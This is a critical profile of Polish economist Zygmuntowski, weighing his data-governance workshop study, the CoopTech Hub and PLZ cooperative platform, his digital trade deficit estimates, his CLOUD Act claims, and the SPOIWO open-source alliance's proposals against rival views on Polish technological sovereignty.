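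The group's make-up is a bigger problem than its size. Civil society is one of the three actors in the trilemma, but the only participants the article mentions from outside government and business are think tanks and scholars. It mentions no patient groups, consumer organisations or trade unions. It also doesn't give the number of experts from each sector. The group met in a government building for a government project, so officials may have made up a large share of it, which could help explain why the public interest did so well.

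He also left the experts to discuss what "success" meant, which he reports as part of the method but doesn't list among the limits. By his own model, a start-up would judge a data commons by the value it creates, and a ministry by the public services it improves. They could therefore rank the factors differently even if they agreed on the facts, and the average would then combine answers to different questions. Susha had warned that parties with different goals judge success differently. Zygmuntowski published only average scores, with no measure of how much the experts disagreed, so readers can't check how much this mattered.

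The article's boldest claim is that collective deliberation "improves decision-making" in a way that individuals managing their own data would be unlikely to achieve. As evidence, Zygmuntowski points to economic value, the lowest-scoring of the three goals, which gained in the second poll. He interprets this as the group correcting an imbalance. But there was no comparison group. Experts who had ranked the factors twice on their own, or who had seen the totals without discussing them, might have changed their answers in the same way. Some participants may simply have moved towards the majority. The first poll was also not a neutral baseline, because it followed a day of presentations on data governance by a project team that favoured sharing data as a common resource.

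Even with a comparison group, he would have needed an independent way to tell that the second ranking was better than the first. A higher score for economic value is an improvement only if the experts had undervalued it before. The higher score is also hard to reconcile with his main conclusion, that data governance should move towards data sovereignty, which is the side of the triangle furthest from economic value. He doesn't list any of these problems among the study's limits. The workshops are reasonable evidence of what a few dozen Polish specialists considered important in the spring of 2022, but the claim about deliberation remains untested.

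## Cooperative technology and public campaigning

Zygmuntowski had already spent almost two years building cooperative technology when he held the Warsaw workshops. According to *The next generation of cooperativists in Poland*, a 2022 article by CECOP, a European confederation of cooperatives, he began in the summer of 2020, when social entrepreneurs invited him to help them bring cooperatives into the technology sector. He thought the idea needed a short name like "FinTech" or "MarTech" (financial and marketing technology), which people easily understood. He already had one from *#CoopTech*, an Instrat report on platform cooperatives that he had written with Anna Burnicka.

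The group called its new centre CoopTech Hub. Since the hub would promote cooperatives, the founders wanted a cooperative to run it and set up PLZ. CompaBase's *PLZ Cooperative* gives 15 April 2021 as the registration date, so the hub probably worked for some months before PLZ legally existed.

Zygmuntowski is the hub's programme director and, according to Sektor 3.0, chief executive of PLZ, the cooperative that is the legal entity behind it. *CoopTech Hub* (2025), an article by the social enterprise investor NESsT, describes PLZ as a cooperative without top-down management, whose members share the decisions. Polish law requires every cooperative to have a management board, so having a chief executive doesn't mean PLZ has abandoned this principle.

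### What the hub does

In 2022 the hub ran two clubs. One taught people how to start a cooperative or convert an existing organisation into one. The other advised smaller towns on economic policy and the move away from coal. By late 2025 the hub was also helping energy cooperatives start and working on Fairbnb.coop, a platform for locally run tourism. The hub had about ten staff, many of them in their first formal job.

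The hub's municipal work produced a model for "development cooperatives", which appears in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Urban Resilience Package* (2023). Such a cooperative might look after children and elderly people, or grow and distribute food. A local authority, a company it owns or an existing cooperative would found it and provide money and stability. Residents would influence its work from the start, through a consultation or the town's strategy documents. As in Zygmuntowski's public data commons, a public body does the organising and shares control with the people it serves. The risk is also similar, because a council that pays for a cooperative can easily end up running it.

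The hub's main product is the PLZ platform, named after the Polish initials for "Local Resource Platform". A trade union branch could use it to post news, chat, hold votes, organise meetings and assign tasks. NESsT adds that the platform doesn't collect or sell users' data, which presumably means that it doesn't gather data for advertising, since the app has to store messages and votes.

### Which plans became products

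By 2022 the hub had also signed a deal with OPZZ, one of Poland's national trade union federations, for an app to manage unions, which an IT cooperative among the hub's members was going to build. The hub was extending the PLZ app to deliver aid to Ukrainian refugees, of whom Poland then had more than two million. It also planned a program to generate the bylaws a new cooperative needs, with legal help from a Polish union of worker cooperatives.

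NESsT's article, published three years later, mentions none of them. Trade unions use the PLZ platform, so the work for OPZZ may have become part of it rather than a separate app. There is less evidence of the refugee project and the bylaws generator. Either may exist on a small scale, but an investor introducing a new company to the public would probably have mentioned an app that had reached many refugees.

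The best-known claim about PLZ is that it is Poland's largest digital platform for unions, cooperatives and community organisations, with over 1,000 active communities. It comes from *CoopTech Hub*, an undated text that reads like the hub's own publicity. The text names no competitors and doesn't define "active" or "community", so a community could be a union with thousands of members or a dozen neighbours. The claim may well be true, because few companies build software for this market, but the comparison leaves out Facebook and WhatsApp, where many unions and community groups organise.

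### Money and investors

Zygmuntowski told CECOP that finding investors was the hub's hardest problem. They had to understand "the coop model, and how it should be democratically run". Each member of a cooperative normally has one vote, however much they invest, so an investor who provides half the capital can't control the company. Investors also usually can't sell their stake at a profit if the business grows.

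His earlier research had been more hopeful. According to Instrat, the *#CoopTech* report estimated that investors and funders could put nearly 1.3 billion euros a year into such companies across Europe, including 47.7 million złoty in Poland. The hub's experience suggests that little of this potential funding was available to a young cooperative.

By November 2025, NESsT had invested an undisclosed sum in PLZ through its Violet Fund, to develop the platform and find new clients. The fund backs companies that offer good workplaces to under-represented groups, and half of PLZ's team identify as LGBTQIA+. The investment therefore doesn't show that ordinary investors now accept cooperative ownership.

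The cooperative also earns money from customers. Its sales grew by 38.6 per cent in 2024, according to the business database EMIS, which gives no amount. CompaBase lists ten "competitors" with annual revenues between 281,000 and 301,000 dollars. The range is so narrow that the list was probably limited to companies of similar size, which would put PLZ's revenue at very roughly 300,000 dollars a year. Some of the hub's policy work has charitable funding. Civitates, a fund for European democracy, supports the Tech Sovereignty Task Force PL, a coalition of the hub, the digital rights group Panoptykon and Centrum Cyfrowe, a foundation that promotes open technology.

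### The digital trade deficit

In December 2025, Zygmuntowski supported his campaigning with an estimate of what Poland pays for foreign digital products such as advertising, cloud computing and online marketplaces. It appeared in *Cyfrowy bilans Polski* ("Poland's digital balance"), which he wrote under his longer surname (Oleszczuk-Zygmuntowski, 2025). The Łukasiewicz Centre, which heads a state network of research institutes, provided the foreword and editorial support. The foreword gives his title as "dr", so he had his doctorate by then.

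He estimated that digital imports had grown from 9 billion złoty in 2016 to almost 50 billion, against exports of about 3 billion. He put the deficit for 2024 at 45 billion and predicted that by the end of 2030 Poland would spend more on digital imports than on all imported fossil fuels. Official statistics record this trade poorly, so he relied on an international dataset of estimates. The figures cover products and evidently leave out most of the programming that Poles do for foreign companies. In a second foreword, the network's chief economist calls Poland an important exporter of such services. The deficit therefore reflects who owns the products more than whether Poland's digital sector as a whole earns or loses money abroad.

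In the report, he argues that Poles are "paying twice" for AI. They gave platforms their data for nothing, and now they pay subscriptions for models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others trained on the data of billions of users. He compares the scale of this "theft" to colonial plunder. The complaint about unpaid contributions follows from his earlier theory of information labour, but the colonial comparison is hard to defend. Colonial powers deprived people of land and goods, whereas he emphasises in his own theory that using information leaves it intact for others. A subscription also pays for computers and research, not only for the training data.

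His proposals were more moderate than this language. He wanted to keep 20 to 30 per cent of spending on advertising, cloud services and e-commerce in Poland. Small companies would get a voucher for using Polish AI, and two Polish language models, Bielik and PLLuM, were ready for them to use. He also proposed "public-cooperative partnerships", through which the state would use European funds to invest in social innovation. PLZ is an obvious candidate for such a partnership, so he has both a business and a political interest in the idea.

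### The interview of June 2026

In an interview with the Polish Press Agency, Zygmuntowski argued that Western Europe was investing in its own technology while Poland talked about it. Polish Radio's English service reported the interview on 2 June 2026 in *Poland lags Europe in push for digital sovereignty, economist says*. He said that affordable alternatives existed and pointed to CloudFerro, a Polish cloud company that works for the European Space Agency; Nextcloud, German software for storing and sharing files; and La Suite, a set of office tools from the French government.

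Polish officials had admitted much of this two weeks earlier. In *Protokół z IX posiedzenia Rady do Spraw Cyfryzacji VI kadencji* (2026), the minutes of a Digital Affairs Council meeting, the head of the Public Procurement Office describes public bodies as reactive buyers with no purchasing strategy. An official from the development ministry said that public offices should work out sovereignty criteria together. The ministry had opened consultations with suppliers on a secure way to design the contract for one software purchase, but these attracted no interest because procurement law made the task so difficult. The government was also moving closer to Zygmuntowski's position, however. The digital minister supported a digital tax, which Zygmuntowski had recommended as a source of funding, and the development ministry was preparing vouchers for services from Polish technology companies.

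*Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical by Pope Leo XIV, prompted the interview. Zygmuntowski read it as a warning that automated systems of data processing and decision-making "are destroying democratic society, replacing it with a totalitarian system". The pope is more cautious in the passages that Polish Radio reported. He writes that people with powerful technological and economic tools can shape what others accept as true, and he cites Hannah Arendt's warning that indifference to truth can eventually lead to totalitarianism. Zygmuntowski described the danger as already happening and blamed automated systems rather than the people who control them. In his earlier work, he blames companies and governments, which is closer to the pope's view.

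Zygmuntowski named two encouraging signs in Poland, a new government team for open-source software and the PLZ platform, though he thought progress was coming "too slowly and too late". Polish Radio introduced him only as an economist and did not tell readers that PLZ is his own cooperative's product.

### Can American agencies obtain "any data"?

In the interview, Zygmuntowski also warned Polish organisations about signing contracts with companies subject to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. He said that American "services" could lawfully demand "any information and any data" from such companies on national security grounds. By "services" he almost certainly meant security agencies, the usual sense of the Polish word *służby*. His warning was aimed at deals like those Google Cloud had made with the oil company Orlen, the insurer PZU and the state aviation group, which he had criticised in his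 December report.

He is right about the location of data. The CLOUD Act requires a provider of communications or cloud services to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is outside the United States. An American company can't avoid an order just by keeping the files in a Warsaw data centre.

The act extended the reach of an older law on stored communications but gives investigators no general right of access. They still need the legal process that law requires for each type of data. In practice, they need a warrant to read emails or files, and a judge must first find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. For records such as who contacted whom, they can get a court order by showing specific facts that make the records relevant to a criminal investigation. A subpoena is enough for basic details such as a customer's name. The provider can challenge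 an order in court, and European data protection law restricts what it may hand over without an international agreement.

National security also falls mostly under a different law. For foreign intelligence, US agencies have relied heavily on Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which a special court approves the general rules of surveillance and the agencies choose the individual foreign targets. They must still be looking for foreign intelligence, so "any data" is wrong here too, but a Polish energy company has much less protection than in a criminal case. Zygmuntowski's argument would have been stronger if he had cited this law.

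Customers can reduce either risk by encrypting their data and keeping the keys, so the provider has nothing readable to hand over. This method suits backups and archives, but it is much harder to combine with AI services, which usually have to read the data to process it.

### SPOIWO

In the same interview, Zygmuntowski announced SPOIWO, an alliance for free and open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect, change and share. The name is an acronym that also means "binder" in Polish. Seven weeks later, the alliance responded to the digital ministry's public consultation on the European Union's open-source strategy. Twenty-three organisations signed the submission, including CoopTech Hub, the Polish Economics Network, several hacker clubs and SUSE, a company that sells Linux software. Zygmuntowski helps lead two of the 23, but the submission doesn't identify its authors.

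SPOIWO (2026) called for publicly funded software to be open by default, for a national repository of public code, and for a permanent office to replace the government's open-source team. KIGEiT (2026), a chamber of electronics and telecommunications companies, supported the last proposal, noting that the team's members were unpaid advisers and that the minister could dissolve the team at any time.

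SPOIWO's central demand is inconsistent. It called for a "comply or explain" rule, under which an office may buy closed software if it can justify the choice, but in the same sentence it said that offices must categorically stop issuing tenders that allow closed products. The first version is more practical, because some specialised systems may have no open equivalent. SPOIWO also wanted to spend the money that now goes abroad in licence fees on maintaining open software, using services from small Polish companies and digital cooperatives. Offices would save that money only after they had switched, and during the switch they would often have to pay for both systems.

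The alliance objected to "open-washing" in AI, which means calling products open when they aren't. It gave as examples the licence of Llama, Meta's family of language models, and licences that forbid commercial use. It added that developers of supposedly open models often withhold the materials people need to study and modify the models. This standard would exclude some of the Polish AI that Zygmuntowski wants to promote, because PLLuM's developers built some versions on Llama and released others for non-commercial use only.

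### Sovereignty without autarky

In January 2026 the Polish Chamber of Information Technology and Telecommunications published a different approach to dependence on foreign AI, *Jak zbudować strategiczną suwerenność technologiczną w obszarze AI unikając autarkii* ("How to build strategic technological sovereignty in AI while avoiding autarky"). In it, Krzemińska and Stokalski (2026) treated sovereignty as a matter of managing risk, and measured exposure as the probability of losing access to a technology multiplied by the cost of replacing it. If a ministry has a 2 per cent chance each year of losing a cloud provider that would cost 50 million złoty to replace, its exposure is 1 million złoty a year, so paying an extra 10 million a year for a Polish provider would not be worthwhile.

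They thought Poland should keep control of a few critical systems and use several replaceable suppliers for the rest. It would still need global partners, because it lacks the capital, chip industry and market to build everything itself. A permanent institution, which they called an "operational bastion" and compared to the central bank, would carry out the strategy whichever party was in power.

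Zygmuntowski doesn't advocate autarky either. He wants to keep less than a third of spending in three categories at home, and he shares the chamber's dislike of dependence on a single supplier. The chamber's formula provides a way to decide when more independence is no longer worth the price, which his argument lacks. However, the formula counts only interruptions. If an American court ordered a provider to copy a Polish company's files, the service would continue and the formula would show no loss, although the chamber does want control over data as a separate goal. The result also depends on the probability of a political cut-off, which is very hard to estimate.

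Not all of the industry supports the January paper. In its July submission, KIGEiT praised *Cyfrowa racja stanu* ("Digital reason of state"), a 2026 report by the Polish Economics Network that put the digital trade deficit for 2025 at over 60 billion złoty. The chamber also endorsed the network's proposal to test public purchases for open standards, open licences and a realistic way out of the contract. SPOIWO had sent a letter a day earlier, and in their letters both groups measured sovereignty by how fast a customer can leave a supplier and how easily it can change direction. They may have worked from a common source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

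Zygmuntowski disagrees most sharply with Krzemińska and Stokalski about data. They want a healthy commercial market in training data, with safeguards for privacy and against exploitation by global companies, and consider such a market at least as important as open data. Zygmuntowski has argued since 2020 that data is not a commodity. If a Polish hospital sold its records to a Polish AI company on fair terms, the sale would be a success by the chamber's standards, but Zygmuntowski would still want to know what control the patients and the public had kept.
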